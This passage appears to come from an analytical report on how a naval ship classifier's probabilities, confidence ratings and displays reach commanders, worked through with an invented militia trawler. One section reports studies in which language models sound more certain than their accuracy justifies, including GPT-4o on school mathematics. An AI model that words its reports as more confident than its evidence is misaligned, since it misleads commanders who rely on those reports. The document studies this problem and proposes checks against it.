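| UK | No term | Highly unlikely to realistic possibility | No term | Likely to highly likely |
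| NATO | Unlikely | Highly unlikely to unlikely | Likely | Even chance to likely |

Both figures fall into gaps in the British yardstick. "Highly unlikely" stops at about 20% and the next term starts at about 25%, so no term covers 21%. Likewise, 78% lies between "likely", which stops at about 75%, and "highly likely", which starts at about 80%. The gaps matter little to an analyst who thinks in steps of five, because every multiple of five except 50% has a term, but a classifier can produce any percentage.

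The obvious repair, rounding to the nearest five, overstates how much the ship knows by turning 21% into 20%, "highly unlikely", and 78% into 80%, "highly likely". With the costs invented earlier for public naming, accusing the trawler at 78% has an expected cost of 0.88, against 0.78 for silence. A government that rounded up and named it would be making only a slightly worse choice, but it would believe it had comfortable grounds when the decision was close.

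Calling a 21% probability "highly unlikely" does more harm, because a commander who hears it may well sail on. Shadowing is justified above 10%, and at 21% its expected loss is 0.79, against 1.89 for sailing on. Kent warned in a footnote that calling something important "improbable" when it has a 30% chance of being true will sound much more negative than the writer intends.

It would be better to give the number with the milder neighbouring word, "unlikely" for 21% and "likely" for 78%. The trawler's ranges extend further towards the middle of the scale than towards its ends, and the milder words also match the American and NATO terms. PHIA, the British office responsible for analytical standards, accepts wording other than its own as long as the writer states and explains what it means.

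None of the words can replace the number, because the scales' boundaries are unrelated to the ship's decisions. NATO's "likely" covers 60% to 90%, so it can describe a probability above or below the 80% needed for naming. The American "very likely" begins at exactly 80%, but only by coincidence. The threshold for naming comes from invented values for the harm of each error, and it would rise if a false accusation became more harmful.

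### Likelihood and analytic confidence

Intelligence reports express doubt through likelihood, which is how probable a judgement is, and analytic confidence, which is how good the evidence and reasoning behind it are. Confidence is stated as low, moderate or high. British assessors rate it on the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. NATO defines confidence as low when the information is fragmentary or comes from sensors and sources of dubious reliability. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

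People still merge statements of probability and confidence. In a 2019 paper that the government released in 2024, the US National Intelligence University traced the problem partly to history. Before the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, analysts used confidence levels only occasionally and seldom defined them. Congress then required agencies to express uncertainty properly, and the 2007 directive required a "level of confidence" without defining the phrase, so agencies wrote their own criteria. Senior readers complained, a 2013 instruction told some offices to separate the two statements, and the 2015 directive made this a general requirement. Confusion continued, and most products appeared to default to "moderate" confidence.

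NIU also found a deeper cause, which is that the same facts affect both measures. One of its examples is a judgement, held with low confidence, that an imaginary country "almost certainly will invade" its neighbour tomorrow. NIU calls that pairing nonsensical, and for an invasion it is, because weak evidence cannot justify near-certainty about a rare event. But the pairing can make sense where the base rate is extreme. In waters where 99% of contacts are civilian, an operator who has seen only a radar blip can fairly say that the vessel is almost certainly civilian and that it has hardly been examined.

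For a classifier, the division is easier than for a human analyst, because the two come from different places. The corrected probability is the likelihood. Confidence depends on facts that a developer and an operator can list:

- how many validation contacts scored about as high as this one
- whether the sensor, range and weather match those of the validation images
- whether the system warns that the contact is unlike its training examples
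- how recently anyone measured the local base rate
- whether the militia labels came from more than one list.

The first two items fall under the British "information base". The labels affect analytical rigour, and the age of the base rate affects volatility, since militia fleets move between reefs from one year to the next. The invented trawler would get a low confidence rating on the first item alone, because only 20 validation contacts scored near 0.91. More validation contacts could raise the confidence while the likelihood stayed at 21%.

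An unfamiliar image affects both the probability and the confidence. If thick fog makes the trawler's image unlike anything in the validation set, the crew should doubt the likelihood ratio of 2.33 that raised the probability from 10% to 21%. If the score is worthless in fog, the probability should return to the base rate of 10%. When the system gives a serious novelty warning, it should therefore move the probability back towards the base rate as well as lower the confidence, rather than print only "21%, low confidence".

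*From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate* (Jackisch, 2026), a paper from the methodology laboratory of Germany's foreign intelligence service, turns this into a rule for analysts. They start from the base rate, propose an adjustment based on what they know about the case, and keep more of it the more confident they are. Suppose the base rate is 10%, an operator looking through binoculars thinks the trawler is 70% likely to be militia, and the operator's record justifies keeping half the difference. The estimate is then 10 + 0.5 × (70 − 10) = 40%.

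The rule works better for a human hunch than for a corrected score. The classifier's 21% already includes the base rate, so keeping only half of its departure from that rate would give about 15% and count the base rate twice. A crew that distrusts the classifier should instead shrink the likelihood ratio toward 1 and recalculate the probability.

A navy can also avoid the drift towards "moderate" by writing the rating rule in advance. The rule might set the rating to "low" whenever fewer than 100 validation contacts scored in the same band or the system has raised a novelty warning. The threshold of 100 is arbitrary, but two operators with the same facts would give the same rating.

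### What readers hear

Charts were meant to give fixed meanings to the probability words Kent's board used, but readers who have never seen the chart assign their own numbers to those words. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, the companion to Kent's article, Wark surveyed the meanings people gave such terms and found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement on the rest.

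The University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* shows the spread in 2,091 more recent answers. The middle half of the answers ran from 65% to 75% for "likely", from 90% to 98% for "almost certain", and from 5% to 10% for "highly unlikely". The last range is below the British band for the same phrase. An untrained officer who heard that the trawler was "highly unlikely" to be militia would probably think of a figure no higher than 10%, the point at which shadowing becomes worthwhile and less than half the true 21%. Nearly 86% of the answers ended in 0 or 5, so few people would distinguish 21% from "one in five".

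*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses a benchmark that pools 20 studies of human readers. The average numbers readers gave for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 rather than 100, and those for "probable" and "improbable" add up to 84. An operator can therefore change the message by choosing which possibility to name. "Unlikely to be militia" and "likely to be civilian" sound equivalent, but readers will infer inconsistent probabilities from them. The average for "possible" is about 37%, but readers fall into two groups, one near zero and one near 50%.

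According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, readers also interpret the same phrase as a higher probability when the event is common. When base rates are equal, they do so for events with graver consequences. In waters full of militia boats, a commander may therefore read "likely" as a higher probability, although the 78% already includes the base rate. "Possible hostile" may also sound more probable than "possible fishing boat" simply because a hostile contact is more dangerous.

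Readers interpret probability phrases more accurately when the numerical range is written beside them in the sentence. An online experiment with 924 participants compared four ways of presenting American probability terms. One group saw the range in brackets after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". A second could click to open the full table, a third saw the range when the cursor passed over the phrase, and a control group saw only the words. In the control group, 32% of interpretations matched the official band, compared with 66% in the group that saw brackets. The other two formats made no substantial difference. Publishing a table or linking to one is therefore not enough, and even with brackets about a third of interpretations fell outside the official band.

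### Words against numbers

The UK government uses words because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. Kent's eleven-band chart failed for the same reason. Words are also quick to say over a noisy circuit and easy to remember ten minutes later. *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a Cipher Brief article by a former analyst, argues that even seven bands are too many. The analyst wrote and edited thousands of assessments, saw only a tiny percentage follow the American scale, and proposes four bands that people would use.

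Most of this applies less to a classifier. Its 21% comes from data, the range of 9% to 40% shows how imprecise that figure is, and software can consult a table even when time is short. A commander can compare a number with an action threshold and combine it with a second source, but can do neither with "unlikely". Numbers also let someone check later how often the reports were right.

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested whether numbers make national security professionals reckless. In one set of survey experiments, participants read assessments in words or in numbers, then judged proposals for risky action. Those who read numbers were less willing to support the action and more willing to gather further information. In another set, participants estimated probabilities themselves, and those who answered in numbers were more overconfident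 than those who answered in words. This effect was largest among those with the poorest judgement.

These were survey answers about hypothetical decisions, but they suggest that commanders should receive numerical probabilities, which a tested classifier can supply. An operator with no training or feedback should not have to estimate a percentage by looking through binoculars, because making up a figure such as "85%" may make the operator more certain of their own judgment.

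Human forecasters can do well when they get feedback and keep records. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The forecasts were well calibrated and distinguished very well between events that happened and events that didn't. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, as events they rated fairly likely happened more often than they had predicted. They were more underconfident on harder forecasts and on those that mattered more to policy. The researchers could detect this underconfidence, and largely correct it by recalibrating, only because each forecast had a numerical probability.

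The accuracy of strategic forecasts is no evidence that anyone can spot militia boats in photographs, which is a very different task. But the result is a reason not to assume that a word means the same probability when different sources use it. A commander who has learned from cautious analysts that "likely" things nearly always happen will put too much trust in "likely" from an overconfident classifier.

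The "poets", Kent's name for those who resist tying probability words to numbers, still have one good argument. Kent conceded that many readers are poets themselves and will miss a careful writer's exact meaning. The bracket experiment supports this and suggests the best answer so far, which is to give the reader both the word and the number.

### One bad line and one good one

This is how the invented trawler might reach the commander on a poorly designed system:

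> Possible militia vessel, 91% confidence.

"Possible" could mean anything from near zero to better than even. The 91% is an uncorrected raw score, and calling it "confidence" suggests a judgement about the quality of the evidence, which is poor. "Militia vessel" combines a claim about what the boat is with a claim about whom its crew serves. On Kent's chart, 91% would be "almost certain", and a reader who focuses on the number could reach that conclusion.

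In the area where 10% of contacts are militia, a better report would be:

> A steel trawler about 50 metres long is loitering near the reef. We have received no AIS signal and have not read its name. There is about a one in five chance (21%, range 9 to 40%) that it is maritime militia, which is unlikely but not remote. Confidence in that figure is low because only 20 test vessels had similar scores. We have not determined the trawler's intent. Nets in the water would cut the chance that it is militia to about 4%.

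The report begins with what the sensors show. It then gives the chance that the trawler *is* militia, because a commander who hears "unlikely" first may stop listening. Likelihood and confidence are in separate sentences, as ODNI requires, and a staff officer can see from the reason for the low confidence what would improve it. The last sentence names the signs that would change the judgement, which ODNI also requires where appropriate, and shows the commander what a drone flight could achieve.

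Where 60% of contacts are militia, the middle of the report would read "Likely to be maritime militia (78%, range 58 to 90%)". The final figure would also change, because nets would then lower the chance to about 37%. An operator with five seconds on a voice circuit could say, "Trawler, loitering, no name. One in five she's militia. Low confidence." This still gives the type, the attribution and the quality of the evidence separately.

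In 1976, NIU notes, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using separate marks for the probability of a judgement, given as a percentage, and confidence in the source material, given as a letter. The agency dropped the pilot, although some later products kept the numbers. NATO still grades each incoming item by letter for the reliability of the source and by number for the credibility of the information, so a report that is probably true from a usually reliable source is B2. For a sensor, the grader is supposed to use its known accuracy. A classifier could be graded this way, but a "2" for "probably true" is vaguer than a corrected probability.

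### Reports that a language model drafts

A navy may well want a language model to turn sensor data into sentences like these. The model will readily write "likely", but it is far from clear that the word will correspond to any frequency.

Petridis and colleagues tested whether language models understand probability words as people do. They gave 11 expressions to 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and asked ten times for a number from 0 to 100. The models put the words in the same order as people do and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They placed most of the others somewhat too high, and there was weak evidence that the shift was larger for negative words such as "unlikely". The widest gap was on "possible", which the models put at about 51, against a human average of 37. A model summarising an operator's "possible militia" might therefore treat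 it as an even chance.

Asking the models to explain their answers made each model's answers vary less but increased the disagreement between models, so different software on two ships could interpret the same phrase differently. The researchers also had each model turn a number into a word and then, in a fresh query, turn the word back into a number. The leading models were consistent in both directions, but a few others did no better than chance.

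Petridis and colleagues also describe earlier work by Belem and others, which found that models assign a higher probability to the same phrase when they already treat the statement it qualifies as true. This effect is much stronger in models than in people. When summarizing a report, a model that associates big steel trawlers with militia might turn an operator's "unlikely" into something stronger without any new evidence.

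Duan and colleagues tested whether language models use words of uncertainty accurately, which is harder than understanding them. They collected probability ratings from people for 115 phrases, from "impossible" at 0 to "definite" at 0.99, averaging 336 ratings per phrase. They then prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to hedge their answers to questions in mathematics, science and medicine, and checked whether the hedges tracked the errors. They measured the chance that a wrong answer was worded more doubtfully than a right one, where 50% is guessing. The wording did better than guessing in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics, it did worse, so the model tended to sound surer when it was wrong.

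That measure shows only whether the words come in a useful order. A model could call everything "almost certain" or "very likely", put most of its errors under "very likely", and score well despite being badly overconfident. Work from 2024 and 2025 that Duan and colleagues cite found that models often sound more decisive than their internal probabilities justify. The models that Michael and colleagues tested had the same fault when they stated their confidence in numbers.

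Duan and colleagues then learned a separate dictionary for each model. Their method, VOCAL, collects a model's hedged answers, marks each one right or wrong, and adjusts the value of every phrase until the values best predict the marks. It keeps the values of similar phrases close together, because some phrases are too rare to measure alone. The resulting scores beat other methods that use a single answer and roughly matched methods that use many. A model's "likely" can therefore have a measurable meaning, but someone has to measure it for that model and that kind of question, and none of these studies did so for reports on ships.

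Human readers also have trouble with such text. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation* (Nias, Aryal and colleagues, 2026), three to five people rated each of 240 model answers to decision-support prompts, some about whether an approaching object was a ship and whether to engage one. Their agreement on how uncertain the text sounded was 0.04, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pairs of raters who had rated at least five of the same answers agreed much better, at 0.60 on a related measure, so the patchy overlap between raters may explain part of the low figure. On average, the answers scored well for plausibility and poorly for showing their grounds. Petridis and colleagues cite other research finding that longer explanations raise users' confidence in a model whether or not it is right. A drafting model that pads a thin contact report could therefore make it more persuasive but no more accurate.

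The safest approach is to have ordinary software, rather than the language model, choose the term for the probability. The software can take the corrected 21%, look up the term in whichever scale the fleet uses, and insert both into the report with the range and the confidence rating. The language model can write the description of the vessel around them. Before the report goes out, a simple check can compare the draft's figures and term with those in the record and reject the draft if any differ.

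## Showing uncertainty on the operator's screen

The fuller report on the invented trawler takes more than 80 words, too many for an operator to read for each of dozens of contacts. On the map, a contact gets a symbol and perhaps a few characters beside it. A side panel can show more when the operator selects the contact. The designer has to decide how much of the uncertainty to show in each place, and whether any of it should interrupt the operator.

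### One label or the top two

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German sensor maker HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, works through these choices for an imagined submarine patrol. An officer watches images from a mast camera that scans the whole horizon. Software draws a box around each vessel and adds its distance, class and a confidence figure. It labels two of the three vessels in view as civilian but cannot clearly classify the third, a whaling ship.

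The designers did not test the display with users. To show that the scene was realistic, they described how to build the software and illustrated it with one hand-picked photograph of a whaler. The classifier gave 28% to "training ship", which the designers treat as civilian, and 20% to "patrol boat", which is military.

A display that showed only the top label would have identified the whaler as a training ship, and the officer would not have known that patrol boat was a close second. Showing both labels reveals the uncertainty, but both are wrong. The classifier was trained on the 20 best-represented classes in a database of the world's warships, which apparently did not include whalers. The top two scores add up to only 48%, and the other 18 classes share the remaining 52%. An officer who sees two bars, one slightly longer than the other, may conclude that the vessel must be one of the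 two. A third bar labeled "something else, 52%" would prevent that.

The invented trawler can only be militia or civilian, so showing the top two classes covers every possibility. In the area where a tenth of contacts are militia, a single label would read "civilian" and hide the 21% chance of militia. But if the classifier split the civilian class in two, with 45% for trawlers and 34% for falling-net vessels, militia would come third and a top-two display would omit it. A safer display would show the most probable class and any other class probable enough to change what the commander should do.

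### Numbers, bars and faded icons

A map symbol can itself show some of the uncertainty about a contact's identity. A degraded icon becomes less clear as the identity becomes less certain, and a blended icon mixes the hostile and friendly symbols. Finger and Bisantz (2002), in *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*, first checked that people could sort and rank five sets of such icons by how uncertain they looked. They then asked participants to identify contacts as hostile or friendly on a simulated radar screen, using three of the sets. The displays showed degraded icons alone, degraded icons with a probability, or ordinary icons with a probability. Participants who had only the degraded icons did better than the others on some measures and as well on the rest.

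Chung and Wark (2016) reported the result more strongly in *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support*, a review for Australia's defence department. They wrote in their summary that adding text to an uncertainty symbol gave poorer target identification than the symbol alone, and suggested information overload as the reason. The "text" appears to have been the printed probability, and the only matching experiment in the body of the review is Finger and Bisantz's. Both papers are therefore probably describing one experiment, which is too little evidence to justify removing numbers from a screen.

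Later experiments by Bisantz and others found smaller differences. In *Displaying uncertainty* (2005), participants bought simulated stocks knowing only the probability that each was profitable. They saw this probability as blurred or coloured icons, phrases, numbers or combinations of these. The format made little difference, but participants did better when the display divided the probability into finer steps. An icon with four levels of fading would make 5% and 21% look the same, although only 21% justifies shadowing the trawler.

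Bisantz, Cao and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing Uncertainty Visualizations for a Dynamic Decision-Making Task*, used a game in which players decided whether to destroy moving objects, which could be missiles, birds or planes, before they reached a city. One display showed a solid icon of the most likely class. A second made that icon more transparent as uncertainty grew, and a third used transparency to show the probability that the object was a missile. Players did best when they could switch among the displays, and adding the probability as a number had little effect.

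Fading already has other meanings on a naval map, a problem that a simple game can avoid. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a US Navy prototype that greyed out historical data, so an officer used to it might mistake a faded trawler symbol for an old track. Other designers use transparency to show that a contact's position is uncertain. Colour already marks identity, and Chung and Wark note that pale colours are hard to tell apart, so a faint red frame might not show clearly that a contact is suspect or that its classification is doubtful.

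Uncertainty about a contact's location may need a different display from uncertainty about its identity. Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2014), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, studied submarine officers locating a vessel by passive sonar, which gives the direction of a sound but not its distance. Fifteen instructors at the US Submarine School each worked on two simulated contacts and said when they knew enough to fire a torpedo. The display showed the range of possible solutions on charts for one contact and listed some of them in a table for the other. The probability of a hit was 80% with the charts and 62% with the table.

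The gain came from the eight officers who taught subjects such as navigation. With the drawings, they hit 75% of the time, close to the 84% of the seven officers who taught the relevant skills. Those seven did equally well with either display. The percentages may be inaccurate, because the article reports 27 hits and 10 misses, a total of 37, although 15 officers with two contacts each should have produced 30 results. The drawings also showed more possible solutions than the table, so some of the gain may have come from the extra information.

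Kirschenbaum and colleagues argue that a display works best when it shows uncertainty in the same form as the problem, such as an area on a map for a question about position. By the same reasoning, an officer deciding whether a probability is high enough to justify an action might do best with a scale that marks the action threshold. Kirschenbaum and colleagues did not test this extension of their idea.

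### Does showing doubt make people quicker to see a threat?

Riveiro and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario*, gave 22 experienced air traffic operators an air-defence task with 119 targets to identify and rank by priority. One of the two groups used a display that showed uncertainty, with line thickness for the accuracy of the sensor readings, semi-transparent circles for uncertain positions, and a number between 0 and 1 for the quality of each track.

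In an experiment by Riveiro and colleagues, operators who saw the uncertainty needed fewer attempts to reach a final identification, took no longer, and reported no more workload. They labelled more targets suspect or hostile and gave targets higher priorities, but their accuracy was not significantly different. Each extra hostile label was either a correct detection or a false alarm, and the experiment may have been too small to show which had increased. Riveiro and colleagues suggest that experts assume the worst when they see uncertainty and safety is at stake.

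*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) found a similar shift among soldiers. Participants in virtual reality watched a figure walk towards them down a street and judged from its camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy. A plain box surrounded the figure. In two of the three conditions, the software's threat estimate appeared above the box, as a bar that filled up or a row of ten dots. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached.

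The analysis included 29 of the 36 soldiers who took part. Neither the bar nor the dots reduced errors overall. With the plain box, the soldiers were cautious about calling anyone an enemy. When a clearly patterned figure started 75 metres away, 18% of their "enemy" calls were wrong, compared with 38% of their "friendly" calls. With the dots, 33% of the "enemy" calls were wrong, so the soldiers had lost much of that caution. The bar appeared to have the same effect, but the article gives its error rate as 39% with an interval of 1% to 22%, so one of those numbers must be a misprint. When the figure started at 50 metres, the soldiers stayed cautious with all three displays.

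Gardony and colleagues think the soldiers trusted the software more when they could not see well. The intervals around the 18% and 33% figures overlap, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But an operator would lean on the software for a contact like a distant trawler in haze, and the dots seem to have led soldiers to mistake more friends for enemies.

The missile game gave a similar result. When Bisantz and colleagues made the probabilities visible, players engaged objects when they were farther from the city and less likely to be missiles. The players may have been right, because destroying a bird does much less harm than losing part of a city. At a disputed reef in peacetime, a false alarm can do far more harm than a miss, so a display that makes operators quicker to mark a trawler as suspect could be harmful even if its numbers are always correct.

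### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the experiments compared different things. Riveiro et al. and Gardony et al. each compared a display that showed uncertainty with one that did not, and found no overall gain in accuracy. Finger and Bisantz showed all their participants uncertainty in some form and compared how well the different forms worked. Both results can be true, since the choice of icon might matter a little even if showing uncertainty does not make experienced people more accurate.

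Expertise explains some of the remaining differences in results. The submarine instructors, who knew the task, gained nothing from better drawings, and the air traffic operators, who were also experienced, were no more accurate with uncertainty displayed. Chung and Wark describe an experiment with 52 US marines in a simulated command post, in which experienced marines acted faster than inexperienced ones while the situation was still unclear. In another study, less experienced marines tended to wait when uncertainty was high. A junior operator may therefore need more help from the display than the commander does. Watch teams include both, so a designer should test a display on both groups.

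Whether showing uncertainty helps may also depend on how hard the decision is. In one study in the review, shading a map to show uncertainty helped people make an easy decision, choosing a site for a conservation area, but not a hard one, choosing a site for an airport. Identifying an ambiguous trawler is closer to the hard decision.

The effect of time pressure is much less clear. Gardony's soldiers responded in about 3 seconds on average and the submarine officers took about 10 minutes, but the two groups also had different tasks and displays. The marines in the command post who had less time also had less uncertainty, so that experiment cannot separate the two effects. The most useful clue in the review is a study in which people under time pressure made worse decisions with more detailed information but thought they had done better. Operators' opinions of a display are therefore a poor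 substitute for measuring their decisions.

Padilla, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Uncertainty Visualization*, concluded that no format is sure to improve decisions in every field, and that showing uncertainty may not improve judgement at all. Bartlett and McCarley, in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, tested whether a better format would help people combine an automated aid's judgement with their own, and found that format had no effect on how they depended on the aid. For a navy, choosing between a bar and a row of dots is therefore less urgent than making sure the number they display is correct.

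### Explanations, shown always or on request

In the submarine design, the officer can open a view that explains the two labels for the whaler. The software overlays a heatmap on the picture, colouring the parts that raised a label's score. The method, called RISE, hides random parts of the picture, records the score for what remains, and repeats this many times. Each point's colour reflects the average score when that point was visible. If the "patrol boat" score tends to drop when the harpoon is hidden, the heatmap highlights the harpoon.

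The heatmap for the military label highlighted the bow, and the one for the civilian label highlighted the rigging. The officer zoomed in on the bow, recognised a harpoon, and concluded that the contact was a fishing boat.

This is an attractive use of a heatmap because it directs a person who knows about harpoons to look at one. But the officer solved the problem by zooming in, and might have done so without the heatmap. A fair test would give some officers only the zoom and others both the zoom and the heatmap, across many vessels, including some that the classifier identifies correctly. When the heatmap highlights the gun on a real patrol boat, the officer also needs to know that the gun is good evidence for the classification.

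For the trawler, a heatmap would probably highlight the hull, the wheelhouse or the deck gear, none of which shows who directs the crew. It might even make the label more convincing because it looks like evidence. Heatmaps could be more useful to developers than to operators. If one highlighted the neighbouring boats or the calm water in photographs from Whitsun Reef, developers would know that the classifier had learned the scene rather than the vessel.

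A written list of evidence suits the trawler better. The US Navy started the programme behind Morrison's prototype after the *Vincennes* disaster. One panel of the prototype listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of a contact, the data still missing, and the assumptions an officer had to make to accept that assessment. The designers wanted to counter people's tendency to look only for confirming evidence. Commanding officers and tactical action officers rated this panel a substantial help when the data conflicted and they had time to read the panel, though they used the quick-look panels more.

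Eight expert teams each ran two scenarios with the prototype and two without it. With the prototype, they identified more of the critical contacts early and more often took defensive action in time against imminent threats, without issuing more warnings or pointing targeting radars at more aircraft. The researchers could not test each panel separately, so how much the list of evidence contributed is unknown. They dropped another panel, which used coloured squares to show how well a contact matched the template of a known threat, because officers did not like it or use it as intended. A bare match score from a classifier gives an officer much the same kind of information.

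Tatasciore and Loft (2024) give more direct evidence that reasons help where confidence figures do not. They varied whether an automated adviser showed its reasoning and whether it showed how likely it was to be right in each case. Showing the reasoning made people more accurate in deciding when to use the advice, and faster when they decided correctly. Showing the likelihood did not improve accuracy. The journal published a *Correction* (2025), so anyone who needs the detailed figures should read both. Reasoning gives an operator something to check against the tactical picture, which a confidence figure does not. The commander still needs the probability to compare with an action threshold, so the finding supports showing both.

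The explanation could stay on screen all the time or appear only when the operator opens it. Players in the missile game did best when they could switch displays, but *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues) found that letting operators choose how much explanation they saw made them no more accurate than a fixed setting. These results may be compatible, because the players were switching between displays that suit different moments, one showing what an object probably was and the other how likely it was to be a missile, whereas the operators were choosing how much to read. A confident operator may also be the least likely to open an explanation. The panel should therefore always show the probability and the missing evidence, while a heatmap can appear on request.

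### A warning that interrupts or one that waits

When the software cannot classify the whaler, a warning covers the officer's main screen. It shows the scores for both labels and states that mistaking a warship for a civilian vessel would harm the submarine, while the opposite mistake would harm civilians. The officer has to click "analyse" to continue, and the software logs the click. Another panel then simulates both cases. A fishing boat is no threat but might collide with the submarine, while a warship on the same course and at the same speed would appear to be attacking.

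The best part of the design is that it states the consequences of a false alarm and a miss to the person who must weigh them. However, it doesn't show how serious each would be compared with the other. If Riveiro and colleagues are right that experts assume the worst, a line about harm to one's own submarine could push a nervous officer towards "military". In the scenario, the officer dives to avoid a collision, and diving would probably also have been sensible if the vessel had been a warship. A display could point out when the same action suits both labels, so that the officer does not have to identify the vessel first.

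Logging the officer's click on a warning helps an investigator reconstruct what the officer saw, but it does not show that the officer understood the warning. An officer who has dismissed forty warnings that day may click without reading.

The greater weakness is that the warning depends on similarly low scores, which HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB treat as the sign of uncertainty. If the harpoon had scored 95% for "patrol boat", the warning would not have appeared, nobody would have had to look at the consequences, and the box on the screen would have looked as trustworthy as the other two. The heatmap could still have exposed the mistake, but only if the officer had a reason to open it. Likewise, the software would not have warned the officer if one of the two vessels marked civilian had been a disguised warship with a high civilian score. In Awais and colleagues' tests, this sort of trigger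 sometimes did worse than guessing.

A low-score warning can miss many classification errors. If each of the invented patrol ship's 100 validation contacts gets the label with the higher score, about 38 labels are wrong. A warning for the 20 contacts with scores near 0.5 covers 10 of those errors. Extending it to the 60 contacts with scores near 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 covers 26, but interrupts the operator for most vessels and still misses 12. Six of those 12 are civilian boats with scores near 0.91, like the trawler's.

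Correcting the scores first exposes the confident errors, but a warning set to appear below 80% would then appear for every contact. After correction, none of the 100 contacts has more than a 70% probability of belonging to either class.

It makes more sense to interrupt operators when they are about to act on the label. An operator may look at hundreds of contacts in a watch but mark only a few as suspect or neutral. If the operator marks the trawler suspect, the screen could ask for confirmation with the line "One in five chance of militia. This turns the track red on every ship's display." If the operator marks it neutral, the line could read "One in five chance of militia, enough to justify shadowing." Both prompts would appear whatever the classifier's raw score.

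Less urgent changes can wait until the officer is ready to look. A later version of the Navy prototype, which the eight teams did not test, put a small button beside each important contact that turned cyan when there was a new alert and grey once the officer had looked. Its designers arranged the panels side by side so that no window covered important data, unlike a pop-up over the periscope picture. The earlier version listed alerts as text, which officers found harder to use than the graphic panels. None of these experiments compared a warning that interrupts with one that waits, so a navy would have to run that comparison itself.

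### A display for the invented trawler

In the area where 10% of contacts are militia, the map would show the trawler as a solid fishing-vessel icon, because there is little doubt about its type. Its frame would stay yellow, for unknown, with "M 21%" beside it. The icon would not fade. When the operator selects the trawler, the side panel would open with this text:

> Trawler, about 50 metres. Name not read. No AIS received.
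> Militia: unlikely, 21% (range 9 to 40%). Civilian: 79%.
> Confidence low: only 20 test vessels had similar scores.
> Intent: not determined.

A horizontal scale below the text would run from 0 to 100%, with a mark at 21% and a lighter band from 9% to 40%. Three ticks would show the thresholds for shadowing, public naming and disabling fire, and the command could move them during the patrol. The raw score of 0.91 would not appear on this panel.

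Next to the scale, a short list would give the evidence:

- For: the classifier finds that the hull resembles known militia boats.
- Against: nine in ten vessels here are civilian.
- Missing: name, and whether there are nets in the water.
- Assumed: the picture is like the test pictures, and the local share of militia is up to date.

The list would separate facts already included in the 21% from facts that are not, so that nobody counts the hull twice. The panel could show, beside "nets in the water", that the 21% would fall to 4% if a drone saw nets and rise to 37% if it saw none. A button would open the photograph, with the heatmap as an option.

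In an area where 60% of contacts are militia, the mark would move to 78% and the band would extend to both sides of the tick for public naming, so the officer would see at once that the decision is still open. If the system gave a novelty warning in fog, the panel would display "picture unlike test data". In the first area, the mark would then return to the base rate, which is at the tick for shadowing, and the photograph would be the first thing to improve.

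## Whether operators rely on the system as much as they should

Even if the panel's 21% for the invented trawler is correct, the crew can misuse it. One officer may see the word "militia" and treat the matter as settled. Another, tired of alerts that came to nothing, may ignore the panel and sail on. Reliance is how far a person follows a system's output, and it is appropriate when it matches how good the output is. At 21%, with the thresholds used so far, appropriate reliance means shadowing the trawler but not accusing its crew.

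Operators over-rely on a system when they follow its output when it is wrong, and under-rely on it when they reject its output when it is right. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a summary of Canadian defence research, calls these misuse and disuse. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, trace much of the problem to trust, which guides people's reliance when a system is too complex for them to understand fully. An officer on a patrol ship cannot inspect a neural network, so the officer's reliance on it will probably depend a good deal on trust.

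Relying too much and relying too little on automated systems have both contributed to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence batteries with faulty automated tracking and identification killed three people. The units routinely defaulted to the automated settings. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the *Vincennes* as the opposite case. By their account, the cruiser's combat system had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

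Operators can also over-rely on the system by doing nothing because it raised no alert, which researchers call an error of omission. Suppose the patrol ship's crew looked closely only at contacts with a militia score of at least 0.5. In the validation set, 14 of the 50 militia boats scored near 0.09 or 0.30, so the crew would not look closely at about 28% of militia boats.

### Measuring reliance

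People should follow a good aid often, so counting how often they follow it doesn't show whether they rely on it too much or too little. The Canadian researchers used signal detection theory, which describes a person's decisions with two numbers. Sensitivity is how well the person tells the classes apart, and response bias is how much evidence the person needs before calling something an enemy. Both are calculated from the rates of hits and false alarms. If the share of enemies and how harmful each kind of error is are known, researchers can calculate the best response bias and compare it with a person's actual bias.

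The action thresholds give the same calculation for the trawler. Acting is worthwhile when the odds of militia exceed F/M. Those odds are the base-rate odds times the likelihood ratio, so the officer should act when

likelihood ratio > (civilian share / militia share) × (F / M)

Where 10% of contacts are militia, shadowing needs a likelihood ratio above 9 × 1/9 = 1, and public naming needs one above 9 × 4 = 36. The classifier's evidence on the trawler has a ratio of 2.33, which is enough for shadowing but far too low for naming. An officer whose record in that area showed public naming at ratios of 5 or 10 would be over-relying on the classifier, whatever the officer said about trusting it.

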